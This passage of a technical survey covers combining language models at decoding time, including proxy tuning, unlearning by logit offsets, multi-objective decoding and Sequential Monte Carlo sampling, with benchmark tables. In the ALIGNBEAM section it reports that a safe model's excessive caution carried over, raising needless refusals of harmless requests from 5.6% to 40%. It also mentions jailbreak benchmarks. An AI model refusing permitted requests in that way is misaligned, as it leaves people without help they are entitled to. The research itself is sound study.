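| 7B code expert alone | 68.9 | 53.6 |
| Composite with 13B base | 65.7 | 42.8 |
| Composite with 70B base | 70.7 | 50.6 |
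| 70B, directly tuned on code | 89.2 | 67.6 |

The composite beat the small expert in only one of four comparisons, and with the 13B base it was 11 points worse on DS-1000. In the regrouped formula, the composite is the code expert plus the difference between two general-purpose models. Liu and colleagues suggest that more general pretraining does little to help a model that has already specialised. If so, that difference mostly adds noise to the expert's choices, which could explain the lower scores.

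General pretraining was more useful for trivia, because the larger untuned model had learned more facts. With a 7B expert tuned on trivia questions, the 70B composite scored 62.7, compared with 55.8 for the expert alone and 63.1 for tuning the 70B model directly.

### When small and large models shift differently

Proxy tuning reproduces direct tuning at a given step if tuning would have changed the large model's logits by the same amounts as the small model's:

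$$\ell_L^+ - \ell_L \approx \ell_S^+ - \ell_S + c$$

Here $\ell_L^+$ stands for the logits of the large model that nobody has trained, and $c$ is a constant that softmax cancels.

The down-scaling experiment is evidence that tuning shifts small and large models in only roughly the same way. If the shifts were identical, a small base model with a large model's offset would behave just like the small tuned model, but it was more helpful.

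Even if a small and a large model were tuned perfectly on the same reward, their token-level offsets would differ. Such tuning multiplies a token's probability by the average of $e^{R/\beta}$ over the untuned model's continuations from that token, up to a constant. The offset therefore depends on how well that model would finish. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, $\beta$ is 0.5, and the next token begins either a careful calculation or a quick guess. If the large model would get the calculation right 90% of the time and the guess 40%, tuning multiplies its odds of calculating by 1.9. If the small model would get the calculation right 10% of the time and the guess 30%, tuning multiplies its odds of guessing by 1.8. Adding the small model's offset to the large model would therefore push the large model towards guessing.

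A very weak small model can harm the large model's performance. In *On Giant's Shoulders*, Fan, Lu and colleagues (2024) used the 1.1B TinyLlama to steer the 13B Llama 2.

| Benchmark | 1.1B, tuned | 13B, untuned | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 12.5 | 6.9 | 16.9 |
| TriviaQA | 33.7 | 36.4 | 48.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 29.0 | 46.1 | 31.5 |
| MMLU | 37.3 | 51.3 | 39.9 |

On GSM8K and TriviaQA, the composite beat both models. On TruthfulQA and MMLU, it scored more than 11 points below the untuned 13B model. Fan and colleagues then rescaled the offset at every token, on the weaker assumption that tuning shifts the small and large models by the same KL divergence. This raised the TruthfulQA score to 37.1 and the MMLU score to 48.3, both still below the untuned model's. With a 7B expert, proxy tuning without rescaling did not lower the score on any of the study's five benchmarks.

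Tuning can also carry over poorly when the models format their answers differently. In their workshop paper on look-ahead bias, Merchant and Levy describe a large model that has just written "1." at the start of a list of stocks. If the small models would put a ticker symbol or another marker next, their offset gives little information about which company to name. If only one of the small models shares the large model's format, the formatting difference stays in the offset and distorts the output. Merchant and Levy reduced the problem by training the small models on questions and answers that the large model had generated.

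### Long reasoning from a small guide

Recent models often work through a problem at length, checking and correcting themselves before they answer. This behavior is hard to transfer with an offset, because the offset has to change the whole course of a response and the small model makes many mistakes of its own. *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba that does not reason this way by default. The expert had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 800,000 worked examples from DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model.

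ThinkLogit differs from proxy tuning only in that the large model writes the first 100 tokens without the offset. When the offset was applied from the start, the combined model tended to repeat itself and accuracy was lowest. When the offset began after more than 200 tokens, the large model went back to its usual short answers.

The researchers sampled eight answers per problem on four sets of competition mathematics and one of graduate-level science. Average accuracy was 32.3% for the large model alone, 32.5% for the small one and 40.2% for the composite. The gain over both is good evidence that the composite combined different strengths, but it was uneven across the tests. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, the composite scored 19.2% and the small model alone 18.8%, so the large model, with 32 billion parameters, contributed almost nothing.

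Zhang and colleagues also trained the small model to work with the large one. They used DPO on 10,000 pairs of answers, training the model to prefer a correct answer from one model over a wrong answer from the other. The large model was correct in some pairs and the small model in others. This raised the average to 41.7%. On one mathematics benchmark, the plain method scored 62.2% and training on the mixed pairs raised this to 63.7%, but training on only one kind of pair lowered it to 57.2% or 51.9%, depending on which kind was used.

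According to the paper, this trained version closes 77% of the gap between the untuned model and s1.1-32B, a fully tuned model of the same size. That figure uses an average of 44.5% for s1.1-32B, but the model's five listed scores average 50.5%, which lowers the share to about 52%. A 32B model tuned directly on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning reached 57.2%, so the plain offset achieved about a third of the improvement from direct tuning. The large model needed no training, but the composite generated about 25% fewer tokens per second than the large model alone.

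In the published version (2026), Zhang and colleagues add a coding benchmark and report relative gains of 21.5% for the plain method and 24.2% with DPO, down from 24.5% and 29.1% in the previous year's version.

### Removing knowledge

An offset can also suppress something the large model has learned. In *Divergence Decoding*, Merchant and Levy (2026) train one small model on data that includes the material to forget and a second on data without it. They then add the second model's logits to the large model's and subtract the first's. Another version, Rank DD, bans the $k$ tokens that the first model favours most strongly over the second.

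The main test was TOFU, a benchmark in which a model learns facts about fictitious people and must then forget some of them. The aim is to match a model that never saw the unwanted facts. The large model had 8 billion parameters, and the helper models had 1 billion each. The overall score combines forgetting, privacy (whether the model's behaviour still reveals which data it trained on) and general usefulness.

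| Method | Overall | Forgetting | Privacy | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Retrained without the facts | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 1.03 |
| Logit offset | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Rank DD | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Offset distilled into one model | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Best earlier methods | 0.67 | 0.57–0.60 | 0.68–0.74 | 0.69–0.82 |

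The offset matched retraining almost exactly. Rank DD's higher overall score overstates its value, because the method suppressed the facts well beyond the level of a model that had never seen them. Merchant and Levy warn that this would distort a financial backtest, in which the model should judge a past event as someone at the time would have, rather than treat it as impossible.

The small models' offset worked best when scaled up, and the smaller helpers needed more scaling. The best coefficient was 1.5 with 1-billion-parameter helpers, for which a coefficient of 1 scored only 0.59, and 1.2 with 3-billion-parameter helpers. If tuning had shifted the small models as much as the large one, as assumed, the best coefficient would have been 1.

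TOFU is a favourable case because its facts are invented and enter the model only through fine-tuning. On news articles, Merchant and Levy found that their method was only marginally better than the best earlier methods at removing knowledge, and worse at preventing word-for-word recall. Small helper models from other families, connected through a table that matches tokens by their text, scored between 0.44 and 0.59 on TOFU. Merchant and Levy describe these scores as close to the same-family result, but they are well below its 0.78.

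The offset leaves the unwanted knowledge in the large model's weights, where anyone who runs that model alone can still reach it. Distillation, which trains the large model to imitate the composite, addresses this problem and removes the need to run three networks. In a test that sampled answers repeatedly to see whether forgotten facts would resurface, the distilled model did as well as the retrained one.

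### Guidance without the subtraction

Some systems drop the anti-expert and let a small tuned model influence the large one directly. This means running one fewer network, but all of the small model's tendencies then affect the output, including those it had before tuning.

*To Intervene or Not* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026) evaluates Nudging, an existing method in which the large model writes alone until the probability of its top token falls below a threshold, and the small model then supplies the next token. Across nine models and six benchmarks, some pairs scored higher than the large model alone, and others scored much lower. Pairs whose small model stepped in more often tended to score lower, and the correlation was statistically significant on three benchmarks. Limiting the small model to 15% of tokens lowered scores further, from 67% to 58% for one pair on GSM8K. Frequent intervention therefore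 looks like a symptom of a poor match. A developer can check how often the small model intervenes on a few prompts before running a full evaluation.

BlendIn, the paper's own method, averages the two models' probabilities at the uncertain positions and gives more weight to the more confident model. If the small model's top token has a probability of 60% and the large model's has 30%, the small model gets two-thirds of the weight, plus a small bonus if the large model also gives the small model's token a high probability. This treats confidence as a sign of reliability, so a small model that is confident but wrong still gets most of the weight.

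The evidence that BlendIn helps is thin. The reported improvement of up to 50% is a rise from 0.10 to 0.15 on 100 prompts from XSTest, a safety benchmark. On the full benchmark, the same pair of models scored 0.90 with and without BlendIn, so either the sample or the scoring must have differed greatly. Over nine full tests, Gan and colleagues found gains of 0 to 0.02, all within the margin of error.

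*ALIGNBEAM* (Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) uses direct guidance to restore safety. Tuning a model for medicine or finance can weaken its refusals, and the available safe model may come from another family with a different vocabulary. ALIGNBEAM takes the safe model's 50 most likely tokens, turns each into text and looks for a single token with that text in the specialist's vocabulary, rather than converting both models to bytes. About 12% of the tokens have no match, and the default version drops them. It then averages the two models' probabilities with equal weight. It does this only for the first few tokens, usually six, and the specialist generates the rest alone. It generates three responses this way, and a small judge model picks the safest.

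Mixing only the first few tokens can be enough to make a model refuse, because a response that opens with a refusal usually remains one. On the untuned Llama 3.1 8B, mixing three tokens raised the refusal rate on AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful requests, from 30% to 93%. After six mixed tokens, however, the mathematics specialist would refuse and then answer anyway, so the researchers extended the mixing to 20.

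Averaged over five models, refusals rose from 38.1% to 91.5% on AdvBench and from 25.9% to 76.4% on the standard HarmBench set. On the one model that shared the safe model's vocabulary, ALIGNBEAM also beat proxy tuning on five of six harmful-request benchmarks. Accuracy on mathematics and medical questions fell by only 0.4 points, but Chawla and colleagues measured this drop with one candidate response instead of three. They also found that the safe model's excessive caution carried over. Llama 3.1 8B's refusals on XSTest, which checks for needless refusals, rose from 5.6% to 40.0%.

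A much simpler baseline, forcing a fixed opening onto Llama 3.1 8B's responses, did about as well as ALIGNBEAM. It produced more refusals on all four harmful-request benchmarks in the comparison (97.7% against 94.4% on AdvBench, for example) and refused only 1.4 to 3 percentage points more of the harmless requests. At least for that model, most of the benefit seems to come from how the response begins, and mixing probabilities is only one way to control that.

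Controlling the opening did little against more elaborate attacks. On WildJailbreak, which hides harmful requests inside longer prompts, the average refusal rate rose by only 1.5 points, to 21.0%. The finance specialist's refusal rate fell from 42.7% to 33.2%, and the benchmark's judge rated its responses slightly less safe than before.

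## Blending several objectives while the text is generated

Proxy tuning transfers one tuning change to a larger model. A developer may instead have several models tuned for competing aims, such as helpfulness and avoiding harm, and want to set the balance between them for each request. Multi-objective decoding (MOD), which Shi and colleagues built on the weighted product, lets the developer do this without further training.

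### The decoding rule

The developer trains one component per objective, all from the same base model, and chooses preference weights $w_i$ that sum to 1. For each new token, the system does the following:

1. It runs every component on the prompt $x$ and the text so far, $y_{<t}$.
2. It multiplies each component's log-probabilities by that component's weight and adds up the results for each token.
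3. It appends the token with the highest total.

As a formula, the next token is

$$y_t = \arg\max_s \prod_i p_i(s \mid x, y_{<t})^{w_i}$$

If the component models are perfectly tuned, the weighted product of their distributions over complete responses is optimal for the weighted sum of their rewards, as derived earlier. Choosing the best token at each step only approximates the best complete response.

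In the earlier example with three tokens, component 1 gives token A 60% and token B 39%, while component 2 gives A 1% and B 39%. MOD picks B, the compromise, whenever component 1's weight is between about 0.11 and 0.89. Outside that range, it picks the most likely token of whichever component has more weight.

MOD always takes the top token, so it does not define a distribution to sample from, and researchers cannot directly measure its KL divergence from the base model. This leaves a gap in the evidence, because a model can get a high reward by drifting into text that nobody wants. Shi and colleagues printed sample responses to show that the drift was small.

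### Penalties other than KL

Some training methods replace the KL penalty with another measure of distance from the base. Shi and colleagues cover a broad family, the $f$-divergences, in which training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}[R_i(y)] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_0}\left[f\left(\frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}\right)\right]$$

for some convex function $f$. Choosing $f(u) = u \log u$ gives the KL penalty. At the optimum, the slope $f'(p_i/p_0)$ equals $R_i/\beta$ plus a constant. Adding up rewards therefore means adding up slopes, and the model for the weighted reward satisfies

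$$f'\left(\frac{p_w(y)}{p_0(y)}\right) = \sum_i w_i\, f'\left(\frac{p_i(y)}{p_0(y)}\right) - Z$$

For the KL penalty, the slope is a logarithm plus a constant, so this reduces to the weighted product. Other penalties give different averages. The table shows these averages for tokens A and B from the example, using equal weights and a base model that gives each token a probability of one third.

| Penalty used in training | Score of A | Score of B | Ratio of B to A |
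|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.077 | 0.39 | 5.0 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.053 | 0.39 | 7.4 |
| α-divergence, α = 0.3 | 0.043 | 0.39 | 9.1 |
| α-divergence, α = 0.5 | 0.031 | 0.39 | 12.4 |
| Forward KL (KL in the other direction) | 0.020 | 0.39 | 19.8 |

Every alternative in the table gives a component's low probability more influence than KL does. Forward KL leads to the harmonic mean, which stays close to the smallest number in it. Forward KL also makes each component's influence on the next token depend on the probability it assigned to the text so far, and the component that assigned that text the lowest probability has the most influence. Under KL, these probabilities cancel because each is the same factor for every candidate token.

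The constant $Z$ is harder to handle because computing it would require a sum over all possible responses, so MOD leaves it out. Under KL this only rescales the scores, but under the other penalties it can change which response scores highest. Shi and colleagues prove only that, compared with the response that scores highest without $Z$, no other response both earns at least as much weighted reward and is more probable under the base model. This guarantee is modest, because the base model's most likely response also satisfies it.

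### Why the components need a penalty at all

Developers usually add a penalty to stop a model from degenerating during training. The penalty also matters for combining models, because without a suitable one, a tuned model's outputs only show what its reward ranks highest and give no information about the rest of the ranking.

Shi and colleagues illustrate this with four possible responses. The table adds the results of using a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.5$ and a base model that gives each response a 25% probability.

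| | First reward | Second reward | Component 1 | Component 2 | Equal-weight product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 1 | −1 | 65.7% | 1.2% | 17.5% |
| Response 2 | −1 | 1 | 1.2% | 65.7% | 17.5% |
| Response 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 24.2% | 24.2% | 47.5% |
| Response 4 | 0 | 0 | 8.9% | 8.9% | 17.5% |

Response 3 is the best compromise, and the product selects it. Without the penalty, component 1 would always produce response 1 and component 2 would always produce response 2. Swapping the rewards of responses 3 and 4 would then change neither component, so no method that uses only the components could identify which of the two is the good compromise.

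A penalty avoids this if the slope of $f$ has no finite value at zero, so that the penalty rises infinitely steeply as a response's probability approaches zero. Mathematicians call such a function a barrier. KL has this property, while total variation and chi-squared distance do not. Shi and colleagues prove that without a barrier, every method of combining the components, including weight averaging, can perform arbitrarily worse than the best model.

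Some recent training recipes drop the KL penalty. In practice, training stops before probabilities reach zero, so the resulting models still give lower-ranked responses some probability. But the theory no longer relates those probabilities to the rewards, and only testing can show whether these models combine well.

### Tests on summaries, dialogue and safety

Shi and colleagues compared MOD with reward soups, which average the component models' weights, and with retraining a model on each weighted sum of rewards. Separate reward models scored the responses.

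In a test of MOD on summaries of Reddit posts, Llama 2 7B was tuned once for quality and once for faithfulness, and 11 weightings of the two objectives were tried on 2,000 prompts. MOD's Pareto front was generally above those of both alternatives. Retraining optimises the combined reward directly and should do at least as well as MOD, so the retrained models had probably not reached their optimum.

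To build a helpful assistant, they tuned Llama 2 7B separately for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. MOD clearly beat reward soups on each pair of objectives but did worse than retraining when balancing harmlessness against humour. With all three objectives weighted equally, its overall reward was 12.8% higher than the reward soup's. The last column of the table below is the plain average of the three rewards.

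| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Humour | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness component | 1.91 | −1.15 | −0.44 | 0.11 |
| Harmlessness component | −0.83 | 1.62 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Humour component | −0.11 | 0.45 | 1.64 | 0.66 |
| MOD, equal weights | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Reward soup, equal weights | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.39 |

The 12.8% is the relative difference between 0.44 and 0.39. This gap is small compared with the differences between components, and the percentage depends on the reward models' arbitrary zero point. Across ten three-way mixes, MOD beat the reward soup in seven. The three mixes where it lost all gave helpfulness a weight of at least 0.4.

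More surprisingly, the humour component alone earned a higher average than either combination. In all ten mixes, one component by itself earned more weighted reward than MOD or the soup. The composite might in principle earn less reward because it stays closer to the base, but MOD offers no way to measure that distance. The components' shifts may also partly cancel, as Hamidieh and colleagues found with programmed rewards. MOD's advantage here is balance, since it avoided the negative scores that every component had on at least one objective.

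In the safety experiment, the researchers tuned Alpaca-7B with DPO on 10,000 answer pairs, once to prefer the better answer and once to prefer the safer one. They did this with each of four penalties and scored the results on 200 prompts. MOD generally beat reward soups under all four. Retraining, which was possible only with the KL penalty, did slightly better than MOD. For the Jensen–Shannon penalty, their code used the plain KL rule to avoid numerical problems, so the experiment did not test that penalty's own formula. They also tried negative weights, which reverse an objective.

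### Mixing three Tülu models

The last experiment combined three finished general-purpose models from the Tülu 2 family. One was a 7B model tuned to write code. The other two were 13B models tuned with DPO, one on a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue (HH) and the other on broader feedback about answer quality (Ultra).

| Weights (code, HH, Ultra) | Coding | Mathematics (GSM) | Reasoning (BBH) | Toxic responses (lower is better) |
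|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code 7B alone | 41.68 | 33 | 49.1 | 5 |
| HH 13B alone | 26.2 | 45.5 | 48.3 | 0 |
| Ultra 13B alone | 27.4 | 49.5 | 49.4 | 1.1 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.34 | 21.95 | 48.5 | 55.74 | 0.01 |
| 0.57, 0.10, 0.33 | 35.37 | 49 | 55 | 0.63 |
| 0.75, 0.10, 0.15 | 45.12 | 44 | 52.96 | 0.58 |

The mix that gave the code model three quarters of the weight beat that model on all four tests. It also wrote better code than any component, but scored lower in mathematics than both 13B models. All three mixes beat every component on reasoning.

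The equal-weight mix, however, scored 21.95 on coding, about half the code model's score and lower than either 13B model's. A composite can therefore be worse at a task than all of its parts. The component scores do not predict this, and the derivation does not cover the case, because a 7B model and a 13B model cannot have the same base and supervised tuning gave the code model no explicit reward. Shi and colleagues say they did not carefully select the three settings, which makes the good results more credible. But three settings are too few to show where between equal weights and 0.75 coding performance recovers.

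### What happens when components are poorly trained

Real components are never exactly optimal. Shi and colleagues bound the damage using two quantities. $L$ is the largest gap, over all responses, between the logarithm of a component's probability and that of the ideal component for the same reward. $C$ limits how far the actual and ideal components are from the base in KL divergence. If $V$ is the value of the composite, measured as reward divided by $\beta$ minus the KL divergence from the base, and $V^*$ is the best possible value, then

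$$V^* - V \le 2\,e^{C} L$$

If every component's probabilities are within 10% of ideal, $L$ is about 0.095 and the loss is at most 0.52 for $C = 1$ and 3.8 for $C = 3$. The bound therefore allows a much larger loss from the same errors when the components have moved far from the base.

The same assumptions give a tighter bound, $2L$, without the exponential. The logarithm of the weighted product is off by at most $L$ for any response, and renormalising adds at most another $L$. The value lost is the average of this logarithmic error over the composite's responses, so it cannot exceed $2L$. If the components have different errors $L_i$, the bound becomes $2\sum_i w_i L_i$, so a badly trained component with a weight of 0.1 contributes only a tenth of its error. Distance from the base therefore matters only if components that have moved further are also further from their own optimum.

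Neither bound guarantees much for long text, because $L$ is a worst case over complete responses and errors accumulate from token to token. If a component gives each token in a 200-token response a probability 1% too high, the error for the response is about 2. The bounds also assume sampling from the whole-text product, which MOD does not do.

Results were more encouraging when the components were deliberately undertrained. Shi and colleagues trained three Mistral 7B components, one each for helpfulness, complexity and length, stopped after three passes over the data, and mixed them equally. A reward model scored five qualities of the responses. Under a KL penalty, MOD averaged 59.5, compared with 57.8 for the reward soup and 59.0 for the best component. Over four penalties, MOD always beat the soup but beat the best component only twice.

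A model fully trained for one objective can still fall short of the best possible performance on it. In *Merge and Guide*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained one model for factual accuracy alone and others on mixtures that also rewarded relevance and completeness. The models trained on mixtures were more factually accurate. Training on the single reward was less stable, and its KL divergence rose so quickly that they had to stop the run early. Developers should therefore check that each model is good at its own objective before combining them.

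### Token-level reward models

MOD needs a full tuned model for each objective. A later approach leaves one large model untouched and trains smaller models only to guide it. In *GenARM*, Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024) use an autoregressive reward model, a language model whose log-probabilities serve as rewards for individual tokens. It learns from pairs of responses to give the preferred one a higher total. With one such model $r_i$ for each objective, the next-token distribution is

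$$p(s) \propto p_0(s) \prod_i r_i(s)^{w_i/\beta}$$

The user can change $\beta$ at any time to adjust the overall strength of the guidance separately from the balance. Unlike proxy tuning, the formula does not subtract an anti-expert. A reward model that starts as a copy of the base and barely changes in training would therefore still sharpen the output, because at full strength the formula would square the base's probabilities.

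With a single objective, GenARM roughly matched direct tuning with DPO. GPT-4 preferred GenARM's responses on 48% of 300 prompts and DPO's on 45%. With helpfulness and harmlessness as separate objectives, GenARM beat reward soups and did about as well as retraining. Xu and colleagues did not compare it with MOD, but two later studies did.

Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PARM*, trained a single reward model for all objectives. During training, they fed random preference weights into a small part of the adapter so that the model learned to give different guidance for different balances. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *UniARM*, instead used the preference weights to scale and shift features that all objectives share. Both studies tested the methods on Alpaca-7B with 11 balances of helpfulness and harmlessness. They reported two measures, and higher is better for both. The first is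 hypervolume, the area under the Pareto front, and the second is the reward weighted by the user's preferences, averaged over the balances.

| Method | Hypervolume, 2025 test | Weighted reward, 2025 test | Hypervolume, 2026 test | Weighted reward, 2026 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward soup | 69.8 | 1.40 | 68.5 | 1.61 |
| MOD | 90.0 | 2.15 | 88.7 | 2.36 |
| GenARM | 99.3 | 0.80 | 97.7 | 1.78 |
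| PARM | 113.4 | 2.59 | 109.0 | 2.75 |
| UniARM | – | – | 129.2 | 3.58 |

GenARM had a larger front than MOD in both tests but earned less weighted reward. Its responses clustered in some regions and left gaps in others, so asking for a given balance did not reliably produce that balance. It is unclear how large this weakness is, because GenARM's weighted reward more than doubled between the tests. This may be partly because the 2025 test allowed responses twice as long.

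The order was the same when 7B models guided a 65B Alpaca model. For this case, MOD adds the weighted logit offsets of several small models to the large one, as in proxy tuning. MOD had a hypervolume of 96.6 and a weighted reward of 2.94, compared with 114.8 and 1.81 for GenARM and 121.7 and 3.46 for PARM. With three objectives and a 1.1B model guiding Llama 2 7B Chat, MOD and GenARM scored 42.9 and 44.4, far below PARM's 82.1. PARM was also the fastest because it runs only one guiding model. It took 39 seconds to generate 512 tokens, compared with 48 for GenARM and 59 for MOD.

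Joint training seems to produce better trade-offs, but it gives up the main convenience of composition. PARM and UniARM need the preference data for every objective at once, and adding an objective requires retraining the guide. A developer who downloads separately tuned models cannot use either method. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (2026) still uses separate guides, with one token-level reward model for each objective.

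Value models guide text generation by predicting the eventual reward from an unfinished text. In *Merge and Guide*, Xie and colleagues train these models separately, then average their weights so that only one has to run. On Llama 2 7B, the averaged value model's Pareto fronts nearly matched those from running all the value models and combining their outputs. Combining outputs was slightly better in one comparison of helpfulness and humour, while the averaged model was better in one comparison on summaries.

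Other recent systems score pieces of text instead of single tokens. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) samples several continuations up to a natural break and keeps the one a reward model scores highest. *Swiss-Knife* (Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues, 2026) also chooses among candidates, using reward models that the user can swap at any time. It normalises the scores within each batch so that a reward on a larger scale does not automatically count for more. MOD has no such step, so a component whose reward had ten times the scale would dominate the product even at equal weights. *Swiss-Knife* reports the best balance of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness among six decoding-time methods, scoring 0.797 on a measure that penalises neglect of any one objective.

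## Sampling from the product of whole texts

Proxy tuning, MOD and most other systems use a token-level product, renormalised at every step, instead of the whole-text product that the theory requires. Normalising over whole texts would require a sum over every possible text. The two products can give high probability to quite different responses.

### Disagreement that comes later

Suppose two models each begin a text with *X* or *Y* with equal probability. After *X*, the first model continues with *a* 99% of the time and *b* 1% of the time, and the second model does the reverse. After *Y*, both always continue with *c*.

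| Text | Model 1 | Model 2 | Product | Whole-text product, normalised | Token-level product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X a | 0.495 | 0.005 | 0.0025 | 1% | 25% |
| X b | 0.005 | 0.495 | 0.0025 | 1% | 25% |
| Y c | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 98% | 50% |

At the first step the models agree, so the token-level product begins half of its texts with X. They disagree only at the second step, after X is already written. There, a and b each have a product of 0.0099, which renormalising turns into 50% each. The whole-text product begins with X about 2% of the time, because no text that begins with X is likely under both models. The example raises each model to the power 1. With powers of one half, as in an equal-weight mix, the whole-text product begins with X about 17% of the time.

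A simple identity connects the two distributions. Let $q$ be the token-level product and $z_t$ the sum of the multiplied probabilities at step $t$, before renormalising. The whole-text product is then

$$\hat{p}(y) \;\propto\; q(y) \prod_t z_t$$

In the example, the second-step sum is 0.0198 after X and 1 after Y, which turns an even split into roughly 2 to 98. Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid (2026) explain in *Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition* that when the weights add up to 1, $-\log z_t$ is the weighted average of the KL divergences from the token-level product to the components at that step. The product of the sums therefore records how much the models have disagreed so far. A token-level system already computes these sums but discards them.

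### Physicists who are also authors

Chan and colleagues showed the effect with GPT-2. They gave the model two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and looked for completions that were likely under both. They collected 200 completions and scored each by both the token-level product and the whole-text product.

Compared with the whole-text product, the token-level product gave too much probability to "a great guy." and too little to "Carl Sagan." The generic phrase begins with "a", which is a likely next word under both prompts, even though the complete phrase is improbable. The researchers then scored the same completions under a prompt that states both conditions, "My favorite physicist and author is". These scores had a correlation of 0.958 with the whole-text scores and 0.090 with the token-level scores, the latter too small to distinguish from zero.

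The contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the search that produced the 200 completions selected for high token-level scores, and excluding low scores usually weakens correlations with other measures. The result also comes from one pair of prompts on a small model from 2019.

### Sequential Monte Carlo

To sample from the whole-text product without summing over all texts, a system can write several drafts at once and use the discarded sums to choose among them. Sequential Monte Carlo does this as follows:

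1. The system starts $M$ empty drafts, called particles, with equal weights.
2. It extends each draft by one token, drawn from the token-level product.
3. It multiplies each draft's weight by the sum $z_t$ from that step. These are importance weights, which correct for drawing from one distribution when the target is another.
4. It computes the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, which equals $M$ when all weights are equal and approaches 1 when one draft dominates. If this falls below a threshold, the system resamples: it draws $M$ drafts from the current ones, with replacement and in proportion to their weights, then makes the weights equal again.
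5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until every draft has ended, then picks one in proportion to its weight.

With ten drafts in the X/Y example, about five begin with X. After the second token, those five each have a relative weight of 0.0198 and the five that begin with Y each have a weight of 1, so the effective sample size is 5.2. Chan and colleagues resample when the effective sample size falls below 90% of the number of drafts $M$, which here is 9. Each new draft has about a 2% chance of being a copy of one that begins with X, so most likely all ten begin with Y after resampling. With a single draft, the procedure is ordinary token-level sampling, and as the number of drafts grows, its output converges to the whole-text product.

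Convergence can be slow for long texts, because a selection rule can only choose among the texts that were drafted. Kurennoy and colleagues analyse a response made of $N$ independent repetitions of a small two-token disagreement, in which the token-level product picks the wrong branch 62.5% of the time instead of 50%. The number of drafts needed grows exponentially with $N$. The KL divergence is about 0.032 per repetition, which implies roughly 25 drafts for 100 repetitions and 16,000 for 300.

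The system in *Recipes for Steering and Scaling LLMs via Sampling* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reweights and resamples after each chunk of tokens instead of after each token. The method also covers quotients of models, which are needed to subtract an anti-expert. The paper also describes an alternative, replica exchange, which keeps one draft at each of several lengths and repeatedly proposes to extend a shorter draft while cutting back a longer one. The experiments were on mathematical reasoning.

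### From the minimum to the maximum

Sequential Monte Carlo can also sample from combinations other than the product. Chan and colleagues study a family of generalised means with a single parameter $\tau$:

$$\Phi(y) \;\propto\; \Big(\sum_k w_k\, p_k(y)^{\tau}\Big)^{1/\tau}$$

The table applies it to the two components from the earlier three-token example, treating A, B and C as complete texts. Component 1 gives them probabilities of 60%, 39% and 1%, and component 2 gives them 1%, 39% and 60%.

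| Mean | $\tau$ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | $-\infty$ | 2.4% | 95.1% | 2.4% |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 4.6% | 90.8% | 4.6% |
| Product (geometric mean) | 0 | 14.2% | 71.6% | 14.2% |
| Average | 1 | 30.5% | 39.0% | 30.5% |
| Quadratic mean | 2 | 34.3% | 31.5% | 34.3% |
| Maximum | $+\infty$ | 37.7% | 24.5% | 37.7% |

Each mean is the distribution closest to the components under a different measure of distance. The means from the minimum to the product give a text zero probability whenever any single component does, and the other means do not.

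For tasks with right and wrong answers, the average has a ceiling. Its expected accuracy is the probability it gives to correct texts, and because the average is linear, this is

$$\sum_{y\ \text{correct}} \sum_k w_k\, p_k(y) \;=\; \sum_k w_k\, \mathrm{acc}_k \;\le\; \max_k \mathrm{acc}_k$$

If two models are right 80% and 40% of the time, sampling from their equal-weight average gives the right answer exactly 60% of the time. Sampling from their product can do better than the average. For example, if two models each give 40% to the right answer and 60% to different wrong answers, the product puts nearly all its probability on the right one. If they give the 60% to the same wrong answer, the right answer's probability falls to about 31%.

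The ceiling applies only to sampled answers. In the case with different wrong answers, the average gives 40% to the right answer and 30% to each wrong one. A system that always returned the most likely answer under the average would therefore be right, even though each model's own most likely answer is wrong. The proof also covers only averages over whole texts. Systems that average at every token sample from a different distribution, although the two that Chan and colleagues tested did score below the mean of their components.

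### Accuracy on five tasks

The main experiments used instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4. Chan and colleagues combined each model with itself under two different prompts, using equal weights, ten drafts and 100 questions per task. Each cell below gives the accuracy of the better single prompt, then of the average, then of the product.

| Task | Llama | Qwen | Phi |
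|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 37.1 / 37.5 / 41.2 | 13.6 / 9.6 / 15.8 | 26.2 / 27.3 / 28.5 |
| Writing database queries | 36.9 / 39.3 / 41.9 | 54.5 / 52.4 / 56.2 | 36.4 / 33.6 / 35.7 |
| Filling in a JSON format | 86.1 / 86.9 / 88.9 | 95.9 / 95.5 / 95.5 | 87.8 / 86.1 / 87.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 73.6 / 73.4 / 78.1 | 84.8 / 75.0 / 77.2 | 15.4 / 3.9 / 33.1 |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 58.3 / 49.7 / 54.5 | 73.3 / 71.9 / 72.8 | 77.2 / 74.2 / 75.3 |

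The product beat the average in 14 of the 15 cases and tied in the other. It beat the better single prompt in only 8 of the 15, each time by more than the confidence intervals. The minimum beat that prompt in 9.

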